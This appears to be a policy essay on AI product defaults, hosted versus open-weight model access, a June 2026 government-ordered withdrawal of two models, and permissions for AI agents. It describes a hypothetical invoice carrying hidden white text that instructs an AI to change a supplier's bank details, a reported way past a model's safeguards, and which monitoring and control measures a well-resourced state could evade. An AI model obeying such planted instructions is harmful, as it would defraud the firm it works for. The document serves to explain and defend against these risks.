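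Defaults for environmentally friendly options also had smaller effects in the pooled studies. Looking at behavioural measures against climate change more broadly, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that they work after correcting for publication bias (*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*).

Defaults sometimes backfire. People who distrust whoever set a default may choose something else for that reason, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which pre-selecting an option made people less likely to choose it.

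A default is also fragile when the firm that must apply it profits from the opposite setting. Suppose a law requires opt-out enrolment in the pension example, but the employer has to match contributions, so it wants fewer members and offers $200 to anyone who leaves. The 300 mildly reluctant employees now gain $300 by leaving, which is more than the $250 it costs them, so they leave too and membership falls from 850 to 550. The employer has obeyed the law but removed almost half of the difference in membership between opt-in and opt-out.

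Where users' preferences are weak, software companies could cheaply persuade them to switch away from a required default. In the web-search experiment, an offer of one dollar moved 31 percent of searches to Bing for two weeks. A company can also describe the required setting as inferior, or keep asking users to change it, which reaches inattentive users who would otherwise keep the default. To prevent these tactics, a rule would have to cover prompts, rewards and the steps for switching as well as the initial setting, and a regulator would have to inspect the product after every redesign.

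## Default settings in AI products

A company that runs a chatbot can change a default for millions of people with one update. Regulators have argued most about defaults for training on users' conversations, protecting children, switching on assistants inside other software, and marking AI-made content.

### Training on users' conversations

Most large chatbot companies train their models on consumers' conversations unless the consumer opts out. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* describes the settings as of September 2026.

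| Chatbot | Training on consumer chats | What opting out does and leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Covers the whole account; chats stay in the user's history |
| Claude | On by default | Cuts storage from up to five years to 30 days |
| Gemini | On by default | Also stops saving chats to the user's history; Google still holds each one for 72 hours |
| Copilot | On for activity, off for voice | Microsoft can still use chats for advertising |
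| Grok | On by default | Covers posts on X as well as chats |
| Meta AI | On | No opt-out in the US; people in the UK and EU can object through a form |

The setting affects who reads a conversation as well as what a model learns from it. Tom's Guide's *Humans may be reading your ChatGPT prompts* describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media that found OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to read and critique real conversations. OpenAI withholds usernames and uses a filter to remove identifying details, but admits that it makes mistakes. The contractors' screen often included a summary of the user's earlier chats, which can reveal a job or a rough location. Opting out keeps future conversations from these reviewers but does not withdraw those already in the system.

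OpenAI trains its models on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, but it does not train on data from its business products unless the customer opts in. Business customers probably get this default because they have lawyers and can take their contracts elsewhere. The accountancy firm described earlier would get this protection by buying the business version, while a self-employed accountant with a personal account would have to find the setting and opt out.

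Anthropic used to train on consumers' Claude chats only if they turned the setting on. In 2025, it switched to training on them unless users turned the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Existing users had until September 28 to decide.

These companies presumably know what share of users opt out, but none seems to have published the figure, which is the most useful one missing here.

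The law mostly affects whether users can opt out. Meta offers Europeans an opt-out form because of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the UK's version of it. The United States has no general federal privacy law that would require Meta to offer one to Americans.

### Protections for minors

A company can protect children with controls that a parent has to switch on, or with restrictions that apply by default. Few parents switch controls on. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that under 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision enabled at the end of 2022. The same month, Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told a US Senate committee that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's parental controls. Snapchat had around 20 million teenage users in the United States.

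Restrictions reach far more children when they are on by default. Instagram began moving teenagers into restricted "Teen Accounts" in September 2024, and Meta said in April 2025 that 97 percent of those aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. But users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them, so the figure reflects that requirement as well as users' tendency to keep default settings. It also leaves out children who gave a false age when they signed up.

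*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), by the former Facebook engineering director Arturo Béjar with academic researchers and child-safety groups, used test accounts to test 47 of Instagram's safety tools. Eight worked as advertised, nine worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta disputed the findings, and several of the groups campaign against the company. Test accounts are still better evidence of protection than a retention rate, because they show what reaches the child.

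OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, which take effect only once a parent and a teenager link their accounts. A Washington Post columnist got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. In January 2026 OpenAI began using people's ChatGPT activity to estimate whether they were under 18, and restricting those it judged to be minors. These restrictions don't depend on a parent, but some adults will get the restricted version by mistake and have to prove their age.

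Lawmakers have begun to favour protections that are on by default. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines under the Digital Services Act recommend that platforms make minors' accounts private by default. They also recommend turning off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay and push notifications, and not activating AI chatbots automatically for minors. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform meets its legal duty to protect minors. They cover online platforms, so they apply more clearly to a chatbot inside a social network than to one on its own website. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots directly. An operator that knows a user is a minor must by default remind the user, at least every three hours, that the companion is a machine and that they should take a break.

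All of these rules depend on knowing who is a child. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires operating systems to collect this information. Whoever sets up a device account enters the user's age or birth date, and the operating system then sends apps a signal showing which of four age bands the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A parent enters the age once, when setting up the phone, instead of having to find the controls in every app.

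The signal also makes it harder for an app developer to claim not to know a user's age, since the law treats a developer that receives the signal as knowing the user's age band. But nobody has to verify the age that was entered, and a child using a parent's tablet will be identified as an adult. The signal also doesn't protect children by itself, because an app with weak restrictions will apply the same restrictions even if it identifies children more accurately.

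### Assistants bundled into other software

Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the home versions of Microsoft 365 in Australia in October 2024 and raised the price. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued a year later. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. A "Classic" plan kept the old features at the old price, but subscribers saw it only after they clicked "Cancel subscription" and moved to the next page.

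The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan, so the default cost a household an extra A$50 or A$40 a year. If all 2.7 million subscribers had renewed at annual prices, Microsoft would have collected between A$108 million and A$135 million more each year.

In November 2025 Microsoft apologised and offered refunds, according to InDaily's *Microsoft apologises, offers refunds to nearly 3 million Aussies* (2025). iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reports that subscribers stayed on the more expensive plan by default and had to switch to the Classic plan to get the refund.

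Microsoft argues in its defence that software subscribers pay for continual improvement and that Copilot is part of it, according to the law firm Maddocks's analysis, *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026). Microsoft describes Classic as a retention offer for people already leaving, and as a static product that it would eventually discontinue. It also points to a January 2025 blog post that mentioned the plan. Maddocks thinks Microsoft will struggle to persuade the court, because the emails presented a choice between two options and left out a cheaper third. That seems right, since the argument about innovation explains why Microsoft added Copilot but not why the emails omitted the plan without it.

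Other regulators have opened similar cases. The Italian Competition Authority is investigating whether Microsoft made the change clear enough to customers in Italy. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in July 2026 and promised an update by the end of the year, according to its *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case* (2026). Annual subscribers in the UK paid £25 more for the new plan than for Classic. The CMA has not reached a conclusion, but it can now rule on breaches of consumer law without going to court.

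These cases concern what Microsoft told its customers. If Microsoft had described the Classic plan in the first email, it could probably still have made Copilot the default. Competition law can go further. In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the CMA impose rules on how Microsoft bundles its products. The CMA plans to examine whether other AI providers can compete fairly with Copilot. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* reports that a final decision is due by February 2027, and that Microsoft says customers can already use Copilot alongside rival products.

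In March 2025, Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp and placed it in the search bar without users asking for it. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened an investigation that July over concerns that users would become locked in, because the assistant's answers seem to become more useful as it learns about them.

In October 2025, Meta banned rival general-purpose assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp, which left Meta AI as the only one. The Italian Competition Authority imposed temporary measures in December. Meta let rivals back in March 2026 for a fee, which the European Commission considered equivalent to a ban. In June, the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) announced an order for Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days.

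Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" for the same service (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta has a point about who pays, since OpenAI is not a struggling entrant, but the fee also applied to much smaller companies. The order can last up to three years while the investigation continues, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, a report on the full text released in October.

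About 60 percent of European mobile users have Android phones, where Google's assistant, Gemini, can do things rivals can't, such as carry out tasks inside other apps. In July 2026 the European Commission told Google to open 11 Android features to competing assistants free of charge. Google has until August 2027 to open most of them and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

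Google may still restrict five sensitive features, including the one that lets an assistant operate other apps, to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Google and independent third parties will certify these assistants. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement for giving Google back discretion that the Commission's draft had ruled out. Some check seems necessary, because an assistant that can read the screen and press buttons could do a lot of damage. But Google could also use it to delay a competitor, although it must decide each application within four weeks.

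Neither EU decision changes the default assistant. Meta AI keeps its place in the search bar, and phone makers may still choose default apps and sell that position. The decisions make rival assistants available and, on Android, much more capable. The web-search experiment discussed earlier suggests that these changes alone may not lead many people to switch, since users who had to choose a search engine mostly picked the one they knew. No comparable experiment seems to exist for AI assistants, and habits may be weaker because the market is so young.

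### Marking AI-made content

The developer of an image or text generator can set it to add a watermark or metadata to everything it produces. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. This requirement took effect in August 2026, with a grace period of a few months for systems already on the market. The Act exempts some tools, such as those that only help with standard editing.

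California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. Legislators postponed its start from January to August 2026. The law covers images, video and audio, but not text. A provider must put a hidden mark in this content, let users choose whether to add a visible one, and supply a free tool for detecting its own marks.

Before these duties applied, *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority had adequate watermarking. A legal duty could raise that share quickly, because a few companies supply the models behind many of these products.

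The mark also has to survive the journey to the viewer. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video that carried standard provenance metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything, and it put the notice in the video's description. Amendments to California's law address this by forbidding large platforms, from 2027, to knowingly strip such data. They can't do much about a screenshot, or about someone who runs an open-weight image generator and deletes the code that adds the mark. (Whether readers respond to labels they do see is a different matter.)

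### How a default can be on and still fail

Like the employer in the pension example, a chatbot company can obey a rule about its default and still steer people toward a different choice. When Anthropic asked Claude users about training in 2025, the pop-up had a large black "Accept" button for the new terms. The training switch was below it in smaller print, already turned on, according to *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. A user who wanted to get back to work could agree to both with one click. Anthropic could have asked the same question with two equally large buttons, one for each answer, and might have gotten a very different result.

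Wording can also discourage users from opting out. ChatGPT labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone". In *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings*, Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Kantrowitz (2026) that such language appeals to people's sense of social good and hides what the company is doing. Google makes opting out less attractive, since a Gemini user who refuses training also loses the chat history. The ChatGPT switch does not affect a separate setting for training on full coding environments in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so a programmer could easily turn off the first and believe she had turned off both.

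A regulator who asks only whether a protection is on, and how many people keep it, can get reassuring answers about something that barely works. For a protection aimed at children, the share of harm it prevents is roughly:

share of children identified × share who keep the protection × share of harmful contact it blocks

In a hypothetical app, 60 percent of child users are identified, 97 percent of those keep the restrictions, and the restrictions block 20 percent of harmful contact. The app therefore prevents about 12 percent of harmful contact with children (0.60 × 0.97 × 0.20). A second app identifies the same share of children, but only 70 percent of them keep its restrictions, which block 80 percent of harmful contact. It prevents about 34 percent, almost three times as much, despite its much lower retention rate. Companies have an obvious reason to publish the retention rate, because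 it is usually the highest of the three figures and the easiest to measure.

Bundling creates the same problem for measures of demand. Millions of Australian households were paying for a plan with Copilot, but that count includes people who never opened it and people who didn't know they could refuse it. From January 2025, subscribers could turn Copilot off, but doing so did not restore the old price.

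Regulators can avoid some of these errors by testing products themselves. They can open accounts as a 13-year-old and record what the accounts receive, or upload a marked image and check whether the mark is still there. They can also require companies to disclose opt-out rates for each version of a screen, which many companies will have from their own design experiments. These checks take more work than reading a settings page.

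### The case for leaving these choices to users and firms

Companies often know more than regulators about what makes a product useful. Microsoft decided to train on consumers' chats unless they opt out. Its *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) argued that real conversations are more varied than other training data and help models learn colloquial phrases and local references. If only volunteers contributed, a model might learn mostly from enthusiasts and serve everyone else less well. This is a reason to collect data from many kinds of people, but not to make the opt-out setting hard to find. A company confident of its case could ask people directly for permission to use their chats.

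A bundled assistant can also introduce people to something they would have liked but never tried, as offering people money to use Bing did in the web-search experiment. A rule against switching assistants on by default could protect established habits, including the habit of using whichever chatbot became famous first. The case for allowing such defaults is strongest when the assistant is free and easy to remove, and weak for an automatic renewal at a higher price, where the company earns money from people who didn't notice.

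Mandatory protections for minors have drawbacks too. A 17-year-old may want to ask a chatbot about sex or depression without a parent finding out, and a cautious filter might block the question. Checking ages more reliably means collecting documents or face scans from adults as well. Parents disagree about what is suitable, so a restriction that a parent can lift seems better than one that nobody can.

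Leaving the choice to users works best when they bear most of the consequences. An adult who lets Anthropic train on her chats mainly risks her own privacy, though her chats may also include information about her friends. Marking AI-made content is different because it protects viewers from being deceived by the person who made it. Someone who wants to pass off a fake photograph as real would turn the mark off, so a default that users can change gives little protection against deliberate deception.

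## Hosted models, released weights and the power to withdraw access

Someone who runs an open-weight image generator can delete the code that marks its output as AI-made, which users of a hosted generator can't do. Hosting gives a developer many other ways to control a model after launch.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool they can use. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the tool in some ways without giving them the file.

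Restricting how a model is used takes two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the software by training the model to refuse certain requests, or into its procedures by vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or making a copy without them.

Shevlane argues that developers can't get the same result by publishing only part of a model, because no partial release would allow the good uses while preventing all the bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot they feared would give offensive answers. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This made the chatbot unusable except to people who found substitute code online, who could then use it fully.

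OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of structured access. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could monitor whether customers followed these rules, block those who didn't, and change the rules later.

Some controls can also work on a user's own machine. A developer can encrypt the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or issue a licence that expires. Self-driving cars may need this approach because they can't count on an internet connection. But Shevlane considers this approach difficult, since the developer can't see what people do with their copies.

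### What the developer can still do after launch

Many developers also license their models to cloud companies, which offer them to their own customers. This splits the controls between two firms.

| Action | Hosted by the developer | Licensed to a cloud company | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Developer can log requests | Cloud company can log requests; the contract decides what the developer sees | Only whoever runs each copy can |
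| Filter requests and answers | Developer runs the filters | Either firm can | Whoever runs the copy can remove the filters |
| Limit volume | Quota for each account | Usually the cloud company's quota | Only the user's hardware limits it |
| Verify customers | At sign-up or later | Mostly the cloud company's job | Possible for the first download, not for later copies |
| Update | One change reaches everyone | Each cloud company has to adopt the change | Users can keep the old version |
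| Withdraw | Immediate | Each cloud company has to act | Impossible for existing copies |

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered in May 2026. Google, for example, has special terms for customers who use Anthropic's most capable models through its cloud, including procedures for revoking access. It also checks pictures sent to Anthropic's models for child abuse images, separately from Anthropic's filters.

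Hosting lets providers monitor how their models are used, but they don't always do so. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to detect abuse, but lets approved customers have nothing stored. Anthropic, by contrast, required 30 days of data retention from everyone for Claude Fable 5, the model at the centre of the June 2026 case. It said this helped it investigate attacks on its safeguards, and admitted that the policy hurt it with customers.

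### General release, vetted access and restricted previews

Providers now offer hosted models at roughly three levels of access.

In a **general release**, anyone can open an account, and the provider relies on safeguards that apply to every user. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of dangerous cybersecurity work. When they block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that the same rerouting covers dangerous biology and attempts to copy the model.

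Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Over-blocking is hard to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests come from attackers, and a filter blocks 99 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It would block 99 requests from attackers and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99 percent of the requests it blocks would be harmless.

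**Vetted access** reduces this problem by checking the person as well as the request. A hospital's security team and a criminal may ask for the same analysis of the same software, and no filter can distinguish them by the text alone. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to trusted partners who do defensive security work, through Project Glasswing. According to Claw Times, OpenAI has a similar programme with three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5 has standard safeguards, verified defenders get more precise ones, and defenders of critical infrastructure get a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

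Vetting makes restrictions more precise for people who can pass it. A large bank can easily prove what its security team does, but an independent researcher who finds security flaws in her spare time may have no employer to vouch for her, so she gets the heavily filtered version of the model.

In a **restricted preview**, the provider gives a short list of customers access to a new model before anyone else. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, two weeks after a US government order showed how much harder it is to restrict a model once people are using it.

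### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day, while leaving its other models running.

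Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Location would have been a poor substitute, because the order covered a French student in Boston but not an American in Berlin. Many customers are companies with staff of several nationalities, or app developers who don't know who their users are.

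Even a good nationality check would have left Anthropic in breach of the order. If a model had 150 million users who were foreign nationals, a check that stopped 99 percent of them would still let 1.5 million through. When an order allows no exceptions and the provider can't reliably tell which users are foreign nationals, the only sure way to comply is to cut off everyone, which is why an order aimed at foreigners also took the models away from Americans.

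The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic later said officials had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily before the directive, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

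Access came back in stages:

- **June 26:** the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Bove puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies.
- **June 30:** the government lifted the controls on both models.
- **July 1:** Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Anthropic said it would re-enable the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

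The partial return avoided the nationality problem by starting from a list of approved organisations. Officials could check about 100 of them by hand, which nobody could have done for Fable's users.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures.

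The shutdown probably did not prevent much harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the report's one demonstration of an attack. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, made by Moonshot, which has published the weights of other Kimi models. If these tests are right, the ability that had caused the alarm was still widely available after the order removed two models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the government has not published its own evidence. According to Anthropic, the government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

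As a demonstration of control, the case is much clearer. Anthropic removed a model from use worldwide within hours, although it had described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. No developer could have done that with published weights. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe deployments but objected that this order followed no transparent statutory process. (Who should hold such a power is a separate question.)

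A future order could be more precise if providers knew their users' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls to determine nationality. Such controls would probably mean collecting passports or similar documents, even from people who use the models for ordinary tasks such as getting help with an essay.

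### GPT-5.6 and restriction before release

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a preview to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

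The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The ordinary safeguards withhold dangerous information about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

The administration allowed a wider release after more testing and meetings with the company, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates that release to July 9, so the preview lasted 13 days.

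Anthropic and OpenAI both limited access to a hosted model. Anthropic received a binding directive, while OpenAI described its own limits as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse, since it had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline.

Restricting GPT-5.6 before launch caused much less disruption because nobody had yet built a product on the model or organised their work around it. OpenAI also started with no users and added approved ones, so it never had to decide which existing users could keep access. Others had to wait, including, according to OpenAI, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI also said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. Thirteen days is a short delay for most users, but it might be a long one for a security team racing to fix a flaw.

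### Which controls work against whom

Ansari's *Beyond Training* lists 20 mechanisms for governing a model while it runs, complementing an earlier list of 20 hardware mechanisms. Six monitor use, for example by metering each request or tracing it to an account. Seven help outsiders verify claims, such as those about which model produced an answer. The other seven enforce limits, using tools such as filters, quotas and off switches.

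Fifteen of the 20 have commercial building blocks, meaning that at least one large provider already runs the underlying technology. This is a low standard. For example, providers report capability test results, but none of the four signs them cryptographically, so a regulator has to trust the provider's account.

Most of the missing pieces concern verification. Ansari expects that within about two to three years, providers could offer proof that a model ran inside a sealed section of a chip. A mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights, is further off. Researchers have produced such proofs for small models, but for the largest ones they require far too much extra computation.

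Ansari then asked which adversaries each mechanism would stop, grouping them by capability (low, medium or high) and by role (developing a model, running it for others, using it or retraining it).

The controls are much less effective against users with more resources. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and three against a state. This fits their purpose, since companies built filters and quotas mainly to handle ordinary misuse.

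Against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, Ansari rates 17 of the 20 measures inadequate and three partial. Almost all of the 20 depend on the cooperation of whoever operates the computers, and a state with its own chips and its own copy of the model can leave out filters, meters and off switches. The three partial measures are the sealed-chip proofs, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and rate limits. The rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari argues that an operator must still go through a provider's platform to reach commercial scale, but a state running a model for its own intelligence service doesn't need commercial scale.

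Retraining can remove a refusal that the developer trained into the weights, but it can't remove a separate filter, an account limit or a suspension if the company hosting the model still runs those. A provider can therefore let customers adapt a hosted model and keep several controls over the result. Someone who retrains downloaded weights usually also controls any filters and access limits.

These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. The finding about states doesn't depend much on the exact scores, because it follows from who controls the machines.

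### How long the lead over open-weight models lasts

Controls on a hosted model matter less once people can download one that is just as good. Estimates of how long that takes depend on what the tests measure. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in an October 2025 analysis and four months in a May 2026 analysis. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

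The lag may be longer than that. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure the lag more accurately.

For cybersecurity, the subject of the June order, two groups have measured the lag directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step, including one that requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, concluded that the best open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.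 In October, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened.

With a lag of 6 to 7 months, an open-weight model with the cyber abilities that Mythos 5 had in June would appear in December 2026 or January 2027. AISI cautions against this kind of projection, because closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and open models may not match them on the same schedule. As a rough estimate, though, vetting the users of a hosted model gives defenders perhaps half a year, and it protects them only if they fix their systems in that time.

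Once open models are as capable as hosted ones, little prevents attackers from using them. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of open-weight models. The price is also too low to deter attackers. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

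### Resale, copying and switching

Unapproved people can gain access to a hosted model even if its weights stay secret. An approved customer can share a password, sell access to an account or build a service that passes along other people's requests. The provider then sees many requests from one approved customer. Quotas limit the volume, and unusual patterns may reveal a reseller, but nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how much access is resold.

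Users can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, as a White House adviser accused Moonshot of doing with Anthropic's models. Shevlane suggested quotas as a defence, but copying can look like ordinary use when spread over many accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, costs $30 per million tokens of output. If a copier collected a billion tokens through 1,000 accounts, the total cost would be $30,000, but each account would receive only a million tokens and spend $30. A billion is an assumed figure, and a useful copy might take more or less. Filters for copying attempts, like Fable 5's, may catch some of this, but no public figures show how much.

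The shutdown in June also gave customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can take away. No published usage data seem to show how many switched as a result. A large shift would be surprising, because Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and a company that lost Fable 5 could move to Opus 4.8 much more easily than it could set up its own servers. A foreign government or bank that plans years ahead might still decide to switch, because the shutdown came without warning.

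### The case for releasing weights

AISI, which worries about misuse of open-weight models, also lists their advantages. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone. A company can adapt one to a narrow task and pay only for the computing power. The provider can't change or withdraw their copies. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also needs direct access to the weights.

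Released weights can help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster. A hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right about different organisations, since a technology company can install a fix the same day, while a hospital may have to keep old equipment running.

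The June case makes the political argument for open weights much stronger. One letter on a Friday evening ended everyone's access to two hosted models, which would have kept working if their weights had been published. Most of the people affected live outside the United States and have no vote there.

Shevlane responds to the general worry that structured access concentrates power in developers by arguing that publishing a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. For example, a downloadable surveillance model makes it harder for a town to stop its employers from using AI to watch their workers. Shevlane would rather keep control over access and put it under public rules, with governments or independent bodies setting the standards. This approach works best where the public body is accountable to the people affected, and foreign users of Fable 5 had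 no such accountability.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in how long they last. Anthropic's customers got Fable 5 back after 19 days, but a developer who publishes a model's weights and then discovers that the model is dangerous cannot recall them. This hardly matters if people can already download models that are at least as capable, and the benefits of openness should then usually outweigh the risk. If the model is well ahead of those, the developer could host it first, give defenders time to fix the flaws it finds, and publish the weights later. That would give up some openness for a few months but let the developer change course during that time.

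The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for cyber risk reviews covers certain closed models but so far not open ones, which are the only ones a developer can't withdraw.

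## Permissions, sandboxes and identity for AI agents

Withdrawing a model stops every use of it. A company that employs an agent can be more selective, because the damage an agent can do depends on a handful of choices about its surroundings:

- which credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) it holds
- which files and networks it can reach
- which actions need someone's approval
- what the system logs, and where
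- who can stop the agent in the middle of a task

### One invoice, two arrangements

Suppose the accountancy firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A fraudster sends the firm a £4,800 invoice that appears to come from its stationery supplier. He has put his own bank details on it and added a line of white text instructing any AI that reads the file to update the supplier's record. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read.

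| Choice | Loose arrangement | Tight arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The bookkeeper's own bank and email logins | A temporary token that can only draft payments to existing suppliers, up to £5,000 |
| Reach | Every file on her computer and any website | The invoice folder and the bank's payment service |
| Approval | The bookkeeper approves every step | A manager approves each payment |
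| Log | The agent's own summary | A record that the agent can't edit |
| Stopping | The bookkeeper closes the program | The bookkeeper or the manager cancels the token |

In the loose arrangement, the agent asks the bookkeeper for permission to open the email, read the file, update the supplier's record and send the money. She has already clicked "approve" 30 times that morning. If she approves these four requests without checking them, the fraudster gets £4,800, and the agent still has a login it could use to pay him again.

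In the tight arrangement, the agent's token doesn't let it change the supplier's record. The agent can only draft a payment to the account already on file, and the manager can see that the invoice gives a different one. But if the supplier really has changed banks, the payment has to wait until someone updates the record by hand. The limits also wouldn't catch a genuine supplier who overcharges by £300.

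### How often people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before changing a file or running most commands. Users approved roughly 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfectly attentive user approves 99.5 percent of all requests, and a user who never reads them approves 100 percent. To tell the two apart, someone has to insert a dangerous request and see whether the user approves it.

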